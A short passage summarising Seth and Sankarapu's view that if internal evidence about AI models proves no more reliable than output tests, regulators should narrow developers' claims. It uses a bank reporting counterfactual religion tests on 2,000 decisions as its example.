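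Seth and Sankarapu accept that internal evidence might prove no more reliable than output tests. If so, they would have governments narrow the claims developers must support rather than accept weak evidence for broad ones. A bank could narrow its claim by reporting only that changing an applicant's stated religion altered none of 2,000 test decisions, rather than claiming that its model never discriminates.
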